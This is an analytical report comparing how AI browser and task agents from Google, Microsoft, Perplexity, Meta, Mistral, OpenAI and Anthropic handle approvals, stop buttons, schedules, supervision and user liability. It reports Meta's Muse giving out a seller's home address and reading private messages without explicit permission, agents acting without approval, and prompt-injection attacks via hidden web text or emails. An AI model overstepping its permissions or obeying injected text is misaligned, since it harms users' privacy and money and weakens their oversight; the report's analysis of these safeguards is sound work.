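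According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, by October Spark was asking the user to confirm "Sign in with Google" on sites that offered it, and requesting a takeover only on sites that didn't. The task still stops, but the user can restart it with less effort, and probably with less thought about what the account contains.

The halt also protects an account mainly the first time, because saved cookies can keep the user signed in for later tasks, as with OpenAI's cloud browser. Google may delete this data automatically, and recommends that users delete it themselves after sensitive sessions. A user who wants Spark to halt at the apartment site again next week would have to delete the data.

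Confirmations provide a second limit. In TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI*, the reviewer had Spark fill in a form on a library's website. Spark entered the reviewer's contact details, reached the final page and waited for approval before submitting. The reviewer found checking the form much faster than filling it in, which is how confirmation ought to work. This was only one test, on a form where a mistake would have done little harm.

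Google's documents are less clear about payments. Coimbra and Dsilva wrote that Spark hands the task back to the user for payments. Google's October instructions list purchases among the actions that Spark asks the user to *confirm*, and typing payment details among the steps the user may have to take over. Spark may hand over the final step in Chrome but only ask for confirmation in the remote browser, which would explain the difference. If so, users would have more protection against a wrong order while their laptop was open than after they closed it.

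### Stopping the browser and cancelling the task

A user who sees Spark doing something wrong in Chrome will probably press Stop in the side panel. That button ends an ordinary auto browse task, but in a Spark task it ends only the browsing in Chrome. Google says Gemini then "tries to figure out the next steps", which could mean using the remote browser, switching to another tool or giving up. To cancel the whole Spark task, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark's text box.

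| What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Presses Stop in Chrome during an ordinary auto browse task | The task stops |
| Presses Stop in Chrome during a Spark task | Browsing in Chrome stops, but Spark may continue by other means |
| Closes the laptop during a Spark task | Spark may continue in the remote browser |
| Presses Stop in Spark's text box | The task is over |
| Turns Spark off | Tasks and schedules pause, then resume when the user turns it back on |

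The weaker Stop can help someone who needs their computer for a video call and wants Spark out of their browser without losing an hour of research. But a person who stops an agent in a hurry usually wants it to stop altogether. If Spark is sending a landlord the wrong move-in date, pressing Stop in Chrome might only lead it to try the same form remotely.

Google makes the confusion worse by giving both buttons the same name and offering general advice that fits only one kind of task. On its auto browse help page, under the heading "You're in control", Google tells users to press Stop in Gemini in Chrome if they don't like what the agent is doing. Elsewhere on the page, it says that pressing this button may not end a Spark task. A user is unlikely to look up the difference while an agent is filling in a form.

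Turning Spark off is a broader but temporary remedy. A user who turns it off to end a bad task should also delete any schedule for that task before turning Spark back on.

### Schedules

Spark can also start without the user pressing anything. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three kinds of trigger: a time, an incoming email that matches a filter, and news on a chosen topic. A person can have up to 50 active schedules, with at most 15 tasks running at once.

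Google warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". It gave nearly the same warning for Gemini Agent in March. This is hard to reconcile with making active supervision the most important protection, because an offline user can't supervise.

Google also gives conflicting accounts of whether the user's device must be on for a schedule to run. In its July instructions for schedules, it says that Spark runs in the cloud and "keeps working even if your device is turned off". In its October instructions for Spark, it says that schedules will not run "if your device is off". The October statement may apply only to tasks that need the local browser, but Google doesn't say so. Since the warning about offline runs supports the July statement, it is safer to assume that turning off a laptop won't stop a schedule.

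Google mainly advises users against scheduling tasks they find sensitive. For Gemini Agent, it had also advised against scheduling important ones. The user has to decide what counts as sensitive, and Google's examples don't make that easier. In one, Spark goes through the user's emails, calendar and Drive files every day at 7 a.m. to suggest priorities. Many people would consider their inbox sensitive, and Google tells users to be extra watchful when Spark uses Workspace. The risk is moderate if Spark only reads the messages and writes a summary, but an email could contain a prompt injection intended to make it do more.

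A schedule triggered by email gives outsiders some influence over when the agent works. In another of Google's examples, a message from the user's manager prompts Spark to work on the request and leave a reply as a draft. Only the manager's emails trigger this task. If the user instead set Spark to handle every email with "invoice" in the subject line, anyone who knew or guessed the filter could start the task and supply the text Spark reads.

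The confirmation list should still apply when the user is away. If Spark correctly recognises that it is about to send an email, it should wait for the user's approval. The main danger therefore comes from actions that Spark fails to recognise as needing approval, and from those that don't need it. Google says that users must review planned edits to shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but that Gemini can make bulk changes to private reminders in Google Tasks without confirmation. A weekly task that clears out old reminders could delete the wrong ones while the user is asleep, and they might find out only when they miss an appointment.

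## Agents from Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta

Consumer agents from Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta work in broadly the same way as the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The user approves consequential actions, and the agent does much of the rest alone. Microsoft's workplace tool, Copilot Studio, differs because several employees may share the duties that a consumer product gives to one person.

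### Copilot in Edge

Browse with Copilot works in the user's own copy of Microsoft's Edge browser. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the user chooses one of three levels of protection:

- **Light** lets Copilot act on most websites without asking.
- **Balanced**, which Microsoft recommends, lets it use popular, commonly trusted websites and has it ask about unfamiliar ones.
- **Strict** makes it ask before working on any website.

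A site's popularity is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do there. Webmail is popular, so under "Balanced" Copilot might not need approval to enter a mailbox. Microsoft partly addresses this with a separate rule for higher-risk sites, such as banking and email, where Copilot asks the user to monitor its work or take control. This resembles Operator's watch mode, except that Microsoft doesn't describe Copilot pausing if the user stops looking.

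Copilot also asks for the user's "attention and supervision" when it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. Microsoft doesn't say whether this means clicking a button or just looking at the screen. Copilot may also ask about a site that seems unrelated to the task. Microsoft leaves that decision to the user, who knows what the task was, while Google gives a similar decision to a software component.

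Copilot can't use passwords, autofill data or cards saved in Edge, but it can use cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is. Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies before using Copilot or starting with a new browser profile. The new profile is more practical, since deleting the cookies would sign the user out of every site.

Microsoft also advises against using Copilot for financial activity, including anything that involves credit card details, although its list of supervised actions includes buying an item. Someone who wants help with shopping can let Copilot fill the cart and then take over to pay. Copilot doesn't take screenshots while the user is in control.

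Microsoft recommends that users monitor the agent closely throughout, and Microsoft Research has examined this duty in user studies. Edge saves Copilot's screenshots with the conversation for up to 30 days, so users who looked away can check afterwards.

### Who does what in Copilot Studio

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can add a tool that operates websites and desktop programs. Suppose an employee in the accounts department builds an agent that copies supplier invoices into an old accounting program, and several colleagues use it. The duties then fall to different people:

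| Person | Duties |
|---|---|
| Builder | Writes the instructions, chooses whose credentials the agent uses, names reviewers and sets the time limit for their answers |
| Administrator | Restricts the websites and programs the agent may operate, and decides whether the detailed activity panel is available |
| Reviewer | Supplies missing information, answers confirmation requests and decides whether to continue after a suspected attack |
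| Person running the agent | Starts the task, and may have no part in reviewing it |

The choice of credentials matters most when the builder shares the agent. Microsoft warns that if the agent uses the builder's credentials, anyone who runs it can act with the builder's access on that machine. A new colleague could then change records in an accounting program they aren't allowed to open. The alternative is to require each person to have their own access to the machine.

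Administrators can limit the damage by using Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices, to control which sites and programs the agent can use. But they may not be able to see what it did. In a 2026 presentation, Microsoft said only the agent's owner could open the saved screenshots and messages.

### How a request for help reaches someone

In its instructions for human supervision, a preview feature, Microsoft describes how an agent gets help. If an invoice has no purchase order number, for example, the request should proceed as follows:

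1. The agent pauses and sends an email through Outlook. A card with the same request appears in the activity panel, if the administrator has left the panel on.
2. The email names the agent and the tool, links to the run and gives a deadline.
3. The reviewer types the missing number. If the agent wants confirmation of an action, the reviewer types "Yes" or "No".
4. The agent continues from the step where it paused.

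If nobody answers, the run stays paused until a deadline that depends on the time limit in the builder's settings, and then stops. This is safer than letting the agent guess, but it can leave the work half done. If the agent stopped after 30 of 50 invoices, someone would have to find out which 20 were missing before starting again. Microsoft doesn't describe a backup reviewer who receives unanswered requests, so a builder who expects to go on holiday should plan for how those requests will be handled.

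Microsoft has also changed its account of who receives the email. In January 2026, according to Microsoft, every reviewer got one, but only the person who had started the run could see the details. So a reviewer might have had to approve an action without being able to inspect it. By May, requests went only to the tool's builder, unless the agent used the credentials of the people running it. In that case, the request went to whoever had originally set up the connection, and only if that person was also a named reviewer.

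Under the newer rule, the request goes to the agent's builder, who can open the logs. But the builder may know how the agent works without knowing the right purchase order number. The rule also fits poorly with the start of the same page, where Microsoft says the agent sends requests to the person named in the settings. A company that has named someone other than the builder should send a harmless test request first, because a request that reaches nobody would time out.

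Microsoft's January list of supported models had only one active model, which didn't support human supervision. The one model that did was already retired. By May, the list had two active models that supported it, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

Microsoft tells reviewers not to enter passwords, PINs or card numbers when they answer the email, because the organisation may keep the answers in logs that other staff can read. It warns that the agent may ask for such information anyway. The builder should store the credentials in advance, so logins are handled during set-up, whereas a consumer has to deal with them during the task.

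Microsoft tells companies not to treat these requests as a "safety fail-safe" or as a way to enforce their own rules. The model determines when to send a request, so it may send one needlessly or fail to send one when a person would want it. Microsoft recommends restricted accounts and lists of permitted sites, which work even if the model doesn't detect a problem.

The agent also fails often enough that checking its results is important. Microsoft reports a success rate of about 80% on web tasks but only about 35% in desktop programs, where the invoices go. Microsoft doesn't intend the agent for financial transactions, so a person should make the payments.

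### Pauses that don't depend on the model

Microsoft's "request for information" feature lets a builder add a pause to a workflow. The builder writes a question, names the people who should answer it and chooses where the workflow stops. An accounts department, for example, could require a supervisor to confirm the month's total before the agent enters anything. The workflow would pause every time, even if the model detected nothing unusual.

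In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a related control as in development. It would let builders require approval before an agent uses a particular tool, with options to approve once, approve for the session or refuse. Because the requirement doesn't depend on the agent's instructions, a malicious web page couldn't make the agent skip the approval step.

Approving a tool at the start should work well if the tool sends a single email. It may be less useful for computer use, where one call can include many clicks. The reviewer would be allowing the agent to open the accounting program before seeing the figures it was going to enter.

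### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity changed the duties of its Comet browser's users after researchers found weaknesses in the browser. In 2025, the researchers reported that hidden text on a web page could redirect Comet's assistant, even if the user had only asked for a summary. Perplexity acknowledged some of the problems and said it had fixed them, according to United Nations University, but experts thought risks in the underlying design remained.

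Late that year, Perplexity added more points at which the user decides what Comet does. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes the concern about browser agents at the time. Comet may now ask before it takes on a task, and users can do the task themselves, allow Comet to do it once or give it ongoing permission. According to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, Comet also asks for explicit permission at high-risk steps, such as logging in or making a purchase. It shows its steps as it works, so the user can see when it is active.

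These two requests protect against different risks. When Comet offers to take on a task, it may not have read the malicious page yet, so the user has nothing suspicious to notice. The later request can stop an attack that needs a login or a payment, but it may not stop one that copies a message from a mailbox where the user is already signed in. The user's permission also doesn't settle whether a shop has to accept the agent, which is at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

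The mailbox is therefore mostly a matter for the settings. Perplexity lets users choose one of three permissions for a website:

- **Browser Control** lets the assistant read the site and act on it.
- **Read Only** lets it read but not act.
- **No Access** prevents both.

"Read Only" gives the assistant the text of the page. It would stop Comet from sending an email, but not from reading a malicious one and then doing something harmful on another site. "No Access" is the better choice for a mailbox that the assistant never needs.

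These site settings override the general one. If a user gives Comet control of a shopping site and later turns off the assistant for everything, the assistant can still act on that site. Many people would expect the general setting to take priority, and they might not remember an exception they made months earlier.

Perplexity has made such choices easier to find. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that the company brought together controls that had been scattered across the browser. The user still has to open that page and understand what "Read Only" leaves exposed.

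### Meta's Muse

Meta aimed Muse at people who may never open a settings page. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent for billions of people, with "no learning curve". Users message it in its own app or on WhatsApp, and it keeps working in a cloud browser after they close the app. Meta reported more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada by October 2026. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the total had passed 11 million by 9 November.

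Muse can connect to email, calendars, financial and health apps, smart home devices, Facebook and Instagram. Users decide what it may do in each account. For example, they can let it read email but not send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

A separate agent called Sentinel applies these permissions. When Muse tries to act outside its virtual machine, Sentinel looks for an existing permission that covers the action, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Muse can't override the decision, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). This makes Sentinel more reliable than depending on a model to ask the user itself, provided that the permissions match what the user wants.

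Meta expects users to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, while lower-risk tasks they have already authorised go ahead without further approval. Executives told Axios they were wary of users approving requests reflexively, but asking less often makes each standing permission more important.

### The keyboard

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Under one standing permission, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't know anyone was coming and was away when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

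While Meta was investigating, Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) noted that it wasn't yet clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb later attributed the pickup to a standing setting that let Muse send Marketplace messages. He had expected Muse to ask again before a visit.

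If his account is right, Sentinel may have worked as Meta intended, since Robb had allowed replies and the address was in a reply. But telling a buyer that a keyboard is still available is very different from giving out a home address. OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT must ask immediately before sending sensitive information in its desktop app's browser would have been more useful here.

Meta also gives users an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Robb might have found the pickup there, but he didn't know about the appointment, so he had no reason to look.

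In another case, Muse reportedly read a technology columnist's private messages without explicit permission, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. Two cases are too few to show how common such surprises are, but with 11 million users, a problem that affected one in 10,000 would reach 1,100 people.

### Purchases and passwords in a mass-market agent

Meta is stricter about purchases. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which can create a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. As with ChatGPT Wallet, the user can still approve the wrong shoe size, but Link's protections include free returns on eligible purchases, which should make that mistake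 less costly.

These rules suit inexperienced users fairly well, because most people understand a request to spend money and don't need to configure anything to receive it. They may also want to be asked, since *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers didn't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

Users can open Muse's browser, take over and type a password themselves. Muse doesn't see the password, but Meta puts it in secure storage so that Muse can use it again. Someone who takes over to sign in once may not realize that they have given Muse a way to return to the account.

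Meta's staff had months of practice before the launch. Sheasha writes that they gave Muse their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". A new user has no such practice and could connect the same kinds of accounts on the first day. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so it evidently expects some attacks to get through.

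### Mistral's stricter default

Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, asks for approval much more often. It stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. The user can let the action continue, decline it, or allow that function for the rest of the session. Users can also exempt individual functions for longer in the settings, and Mistral suggests starting with read-only functions.

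Under this default, Robb would have seen each reply before the buyer did. He would also have had to approve every message in the negotiation, and after the third he might well have allowed all the rest.

The rule is easier to enforce in Work because the agent acts through connected services whose functions have names such as "Save Comment" and "List Users". Software can classify the first function as one that changes something and the second as one that doesn't. A browser agent often has only a button on a page, and its model has to infer whether clicking it will open a form or submit one.

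## Which steps the products hand back and how much watching they assume

The makers of browser agents mostly agree on which steps are risky but disagree on whether the user should approve such a step, perform it, or leave it to an automated check. The table compares four products as their makers described them in 2026: OpenAI's cloud browser and Claude in Chrome in November, Google's auto browse in August, and Gemini Spark in October. The Claude column covers Auto, the default in the Cowork side panel.

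"General rule" marks a step that OpenAI doesn't name. The step seems to fall under the company's promise to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.

| Step | OpenAI cloud browser | Claude in Chrome (Auto) | Google auto browse | Gemini Spark (remote browser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a password | Takeover, through a sign-in form | Confirmation with 1Password, otherwise unclear | Confirmation, for saved passwords | Takeover, or confirmation for "Sign in with Google" |
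| Paying | Confirmation | Prohibited, though some pages mention confirmation | Takeover | Confirmation, with takeover to type card details |
| Sending a message | Confirmation (general rule) | Automated review | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| Accepting terms | Confirmation (general rule) | Not documented | Takeover | Not documented |
| Creating an account | Confirmation (general rule) | Prohibited | Takeover | Not documented |
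| Deleting data | Confirmation (general rule) | Permanent deletion: prohibited in August, confirmation by November | Confirmation | Confirmation, with exceptions |
| Opening a sensitive site | Confirmation, as for any new site | Confirmation, for financial sites | Confirmation | Not documented |
| Suspected prompt injection | Not documented | Automated review | Automated review | Not documented |
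| Agent stuck | Takeover | Confirmation, after repeated blocks | Takeover | Takeover |

"Agent proceeds" doesn't appear in the table. With these settings, the makers promise some kind of check at nearly every step they document. Agents skip the check mostly when the user has relaxed a restriction, for instance by choosing Skip in Claude or giving Muse standing permission to answer Marketplace messages.

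The same entry can mean very different amounts of work for the user. Google's confirmation before "modifying your data" could apply to correcting a single phone number. Anthropic's confirmation applies only to permanent deletion, which the company prohibited in August but had begun allowing with confirmation by November. Someone tidying an address book might therefore see many requests in auto browse and hardly any in Claude.

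Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta name fewer of these steps. All three involve the user in purchases, but they differ more on messages. Microsoft wants the user to supervise when Copilot sends an email, while Meta lets one permission cover a whole conversation.

### Telling differences

Suppose a user wants to buy a pair of running shoes. With Claude in Chrome, they have to do the checkout themselves. Auto browse can prepare the order but leaves the final click to the user. The cloud browser asks in the chat and then makes the click itself.

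Part of the reason is probably where the browser runs. Auto browse works in a tab on the user's computer, so the user can take over by switching tabs. Someone using a cloud browser may have only a phone, on which answering a question is much easier than finding the right button in a remote browser. OpenAI's Remote feature offers the same convenience for local work, letting people approve an action from their phone while their computer continues working with its own files and programs. However, phone users may decide from a short description without seeing the shop's page.

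OpenAI also requires stricter checks in one of its products than in another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every Wallet purchase requires a security check. Buying the same shoes could therefore require a fingerprint when a dot pays through Wallet, but only a reply in the chat when the cloud browser pays on the shop's website.

How firmly Google promises that Spark will ask before acting depends on where the user reads about it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes an agent that works "even while you're sleeping" but is designed to ask before it spends money or sends emails. Android Authority described a leaked onboarding screen that warned Spark might buy things or share sensitive information without asking in some situations. These can both be true, because Spark may not always work as designed. The warning is more useful to someone deciding whether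 to leave a card saved in a shop account overnight.

The products' rules focus less on accepting terms than on payment, and only auto browse has a specific rule for it. But accepting the terms of a gym membership at $40 a month with a one-year minimum commits the user to paying $480, even if the gym charges nothing that day. OpenAI's general rule should cover such a contract, provided the model detects that ticking a box creates one.

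The companies are most alike in how they handle passwords, as all three let the user sign in without showing the password to the model. Changing a password raises a separate concern, because a mistake could lock the user out of the account. Users of dots always have to change passwords themselves, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

Users are now less responsible for judging suspected attacks. Operator's monitor paused the task and left the user to decide whether to continue. Anthropic's and Google's software now blocks the action first and involves the user only if the agent can't find another way. This seems right, since users have little basis for making that decision. OpenAI says it tests the cloud browser for prompt injection, and Google limits Spark to sites relevant to the task, but neither company explains what the user sees when the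 software detects an attack.

An agent can also get stuck when a website blocks bots. OpenAI's cloud browser may ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA, but if the site blocks the browser entirely, the user has to open the page on their own device and do the task there. Anthropic doesn't allow Claude in Chrome to get past bot checks, so the user presumably has to complete those too.

### Switching to the cheapest electricity plan

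A user might ask an agent to "sign in to my electricity account, compare plans and switch to the cheapest". OpenAI gives nearly the same task as an example for its cloud browser, but its version ends after the comparison. Switching plans is harder to delegate because it changes a contract.

We assume that the supplier lists all its plans on its own website, that the user starts signed out and keeps the password in a password manager, and that the settings are those in the table.

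**OpenAI's cloud browser** needs the user at three points. It asks permission to open the supplier's website, then presents the sign-in form, which may require a security code. It can compare the plans alone but should ask before making the switch, which is a financial and legal commitment. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the agent would ask again if the supplier presented new terms after that. OpenAI also warns that users may have to complete the final step of some tasks themselves.

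**Google's auto browse** also needs the user three times: to approve the plan, to allow Google Password Manager to sign in, and to complete or confirm the switch. It is unclear who makes the last click. The user should take over if the switch involves accepting terms or finalising a transaction, but if the agent treats it as an ordinary web form, it should ask for confirmation and submit the form itself. The agent could pause a fourth time if Google's list of sensitive sites includes the supplier, whose pages may show bank details.

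**Claude in Chrome** needs the user to sign in or approve a login from 1Password. After that, the number of pauses depends on how Claude classifies the switch. If it counts as a financial transaction, Claude isn't allowed to perform it, so the user has to. If it counts as an ordinary form, the classifier checks it against the user's request, and because the request asks for a switch, Claude may submit the form without asking. A field for bank details could trigger a separate permission request. Anthropic has a list of sites where Claude needs approval for every action, but doesn't say whether utilities are on it.

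| Points at which the agent needs the user | OpenAI cloud browser | Google auto browse | Claude in Chrome (Auto) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First time, signed out | 3 | 3 | 1 or more |
| Next time, still signed in | 1 | 2 | 0 or more |

The second row applies only if the user has already allowed the supplier's website and the login still works. The cloud browser keeps that login on OpenAI's computer, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out, so signing out on a home laptop won't necessarily end it.

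The zero matters most here because a Claude user could come back to a new electricity contract without having answered any questions. Following Anthropic's advice to consider Manual when money is involved would prevent this but require many more approvals.

None of the three products has a separate pause between comparing the plans and choosing one, although that is where an expensive mistake is most likely. A household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $720 a year on a plan that charges 14 cents per kilowatt-hour plus $25 a month, and $660 on one that charges 18 cents plus $10 a month. An agent that compared only the price per kilowatt-hour would pick the plan that costs $60 more. It might also miss an exit fee on the current contract, or a discount that ends after three months.

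If the confirmation gives only the new plan's name and unit price, the user won't catch these errors. It would be safer for the user to ask first for the yearly cost of each plan, including fees, and order the switch after reading the answer. This adds a check that doesn't depend on how any product classifies the final click.

### Who has to be there

The products also differ in how much they assume the user will be present between these pauses. The next table lists them from most supervision to least.

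| Assumed supervision | Product or mode | If the user doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout | Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas on sensitive sites (all withdrawn) | The task paused |
| Watching throughout | Claude in Chrome, Manual in the Cowork panel | Claude waits before the next action |
| Watching throughout, as advice | Auto browse and Copilot in Edge | The agent keeps working until it needs an approval or a takeover |
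| Reachable when asked | OpenAI's cloud browser | The task stays paused, with no stated deadline |
| Reachable when asked | Copilot Studio with human supervision | The run waits until a deadline, then stops |
| Reachable when asked | Gemini Spark's remote browser | The task stops at a sign-in page and should wait for confirmations |
| Reachable when asked | Dots | Background research continues, but actions that need approval should wait |
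| Reachable when asked | Claude in Chrome, Auto | Claude continues unless the check blocks an action or Claude has a question |
| Checking afterwards | Scheduled tasks in Cowork | The task may wait, or finish without the tool it needed |
| Checking afterwards | Schedules in Spark | An unintended action may go through |
| Checking afterwards | Claude in Chrome, Skip | Nothing waits, because Claude doesn't pause to ask |

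Manual mode ranks near the top for how much watching it assumes, even though Anthropic doesn't tell users to watch the screen constantly, because someone who has to approve each action can't do much else in the meantime.

Spark is hard to classify. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls the user's "active supervision" the most important protection, in nearly the same words as the auto browse page, but it also tells users to check their tasks regularly for requests, which is closer to being on call. The table classifies Spark by how Google promotes it, as an agent to use while asleep.

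When an agent asks for something and nobody answers, it usually waits. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was a partial exception, since it could sometimes continue without the feedback it had asked for. Cowork's scheduled tasks can similarly finish without a tool.

Waiting is the safer choice in most cases, but it can spoil the task. A hotel room may sell out, a login may expire, or the electricity offer may end on Friday. Waiting may also block other tasks in Spark, which won't start a scheduled task while 15 others are running. Google doesn't say whether tasks that are waiting for the user count towards the 15. If they do, someone who ignores enough requests could stop getting their morning news summary.

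The greater danger is that the agent does the wrong thing without asking. A user who relies on notifications instead of watching won't know, so these products depend more on the agent recognising a risky step than auto browse does when someone is watching the tab.

Checking an action afterwards works best when the user can still undo it. When Spark changes something in Google Workspace, its confirmation links to the service where the user can reverse the change. The user can fix a calendar entry set for the wrong hour this way, but can't retrieve an email that has reached a client's inbox.

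### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues' index of thirty agents is the best overview of how agents handled these questions before the 2026 products arrived. It covers twelve chat applications with agentic tools, thirteen enterprise platforms and five browser agents, including Comet, Atlas and the open-source Browser Use.

The researchers used AI models to search for candidate agents and found 95. They kept those that could do most of a task independently, were publicly available, required no programming skills and weren't confined to one field. Each agent also had to be significant in some way, for example by attracting at least 10,000 searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion.

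Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 pieces of information about every agent, 1,350 in total. Each researcher specialised in certain topics, so the same person judged approval requirements, for example, across all thirty agents. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The annotators disagreed on 37 entries and settled those by discussion. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the thirty provided substantive comments.

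This makes the index fairly reliable as a record of what companies disclosed, but less reliable as a record of what the agents did, because the researchers relied on public information and didn't run experiments. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

Ordinary chat assistants were rated at levels 1 to 3 on the five-level autonomy scale, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where the user is an approver or an observer. On enterprise platforms, a person building an agent was closely involved, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email.

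The gap between chat and browser agents partly depends on how the index sorts products. ChatGPT agent clicked through websites much as Atlas did, but the index lists it as a chat application, at levels 2 to 4, because people used it through a chat window. If the index had grouped agents by what they could do on a website, the browser group would have covered a wider range of levels.

The findings on approvals match the table at the start of this section more closely. Four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as authentication and payment. Three agents for developers required confirmation for sensitive operations, including file edits and commands. Five of the thirty agents offered some form of watch mode.

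Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers found no documented way to do so for four others that ran autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. An employee would have had to interrupt their colleagues' work to end one bad run.

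Staufer and colleagues were most critical of Comet and Browser Use, which they said gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. This may have been out of date for Comet by the index's cutoff of 31 December 2025, because Perplexity had announced permission requests for logins and purchases late that year. The researchers may have assessed Comet before the change, or may not have considered a few permission requests a real way to intervene.

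Much of the market has changed since the index's cutoff. Auto browse, Spark, the cloud browser, dots and Muse all came later, and OpenAI has withdrawn both ChatGPT agent and Atlas. By November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help listing included pages on Atlas's retirement, the cloud browser, dots and Wallet. The index is therefore a baseline for 2025, and its levels shouldn't be applied to the products that replaced the ones it studied.

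### From watching to being on call

Several changes suggest that users, who once had to watch their agents continuously, may now only have to be reachable. The early version of Project Mariner kept the user in the tab where the agent was working, and Operator stopped on sensitive sites if the user left. OpenAI doesn't describe any such pause for the cloud browser. Within a month of its pilot, Claude in Chrome could work while the user was in another tab.

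Companies have also worked on reaching users who are elsewhere. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records a 13 July update that added detail to the notifications Spark sends when it needs input. Google also stopped sending them to the phones of users who already have the task open on the web. These changes are useful mainly if most users are expected to be away.

Keverenge describes a demonstration of dots that shows how little such an agent may need its user to be present. The dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two meals with prices. After the user picked one, it prepared the order and waited for approval. The user made two quick decisions and didn't have to watch the steps in between.

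Being on call doesn't have to be unpleasant, either. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes a dot that began with little access and asked for more as his tasks required it. He found the requests natural rather than annoying, though he had used the dot for less than a week and each request still concerned something new.

Even at launch, OpenAI applied Operator's watch mode only to sensitive sites, so someone ordering groceries could leave the room, as Fowler did.

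Some products have also moved in the other direction:

- Google added a plan for the user to review before auto browse starts a task.
- Perplexity added permission requests to Comet.
- OpenAI requires a security check for every Wallet purchase, which is more than Operator asked for.
- Manual in Claude's Cowork panel asks about individual actions, where the classic panel lets the user approve a plan.

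Google also still tells people to monitor auto browse and supervise Spark. So the claim holds for what the software enforces, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less well for what companies recommend. Watching used to be a condition for the agent to continue, and is now largely advice on a help page. Over the same period, checks on spending have become stricter in some products.

Scheduled tasks and standing permissions assume less watching than being on call does, because the user may not hear from the agent until the work is done. Payment companies expect shopping to move in the same direction. Forestell of Visa told Fortune that most purchases by agents would at first still need the consumer's approval. He then described an agent asking a consumer who has approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?"

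Many people would reasonably say yes for the weekly groceries. A thousand correct orders are good evidence that the agent will get the next ordinary one right, but much weaker evidence that it will correctly handle its first unusual bill or dishonest shop.

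## What the terms of service make users responsible for

A user who stops approving an agent's purchases still has to pay for them. Approving, watching and stopping are duties the user has while the agent works. Liability determines who bears the loss afterwards, and a user can be liable without having neglected any duty. Fowler never received a request to approve the egg purchase, but OpenAI's terms would make him responsible if a dot made the same purchase today.

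### The help pages

Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome, "You remain responsible for all browser actions". This responsibility covers purchases, messages, published content, and any data that Claude views or changes. Google tells users of auto browse, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", and includes mistakes and unexpected purchases.

Both statements cover errors the user had no chance to prevent. Under Google's wording, the user would be responsible even for a purchase that Gemini completed without permission. Neither company makes an exception for prompt injection, so if hidden text on a web page led the agent to email someone's tax return to a stranger, the user would be responsible.

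Some of the advice on companies' help pages may be binding. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow people to use Claude only in line with any guidelines the company posts on its services. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) similarly require users to follow the company's documentation and guidelines. Either company could argue that a user who ignored its advice to monitor the agent broke the contract. The user could answer that a recommendation on a support site isn't a rule, especially when the product lets them ignore it.

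### OpenAI's terms for dots

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which take priority over its general terms if the two conflict, include specific terms for dots. *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the dots terms to 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began releasing the product. They also cover "related agentic features", a phrase OpenAI doesn't define but which probably includes the cloud browser.

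The user is responsible for what a dot does and shares on their behalf, and must:

- give it clear instructions and set appropriate limits;
- review its actions and communications;
- have permission to use any account or payment method they give it;
- give it suitable guidance on purchases;
- monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

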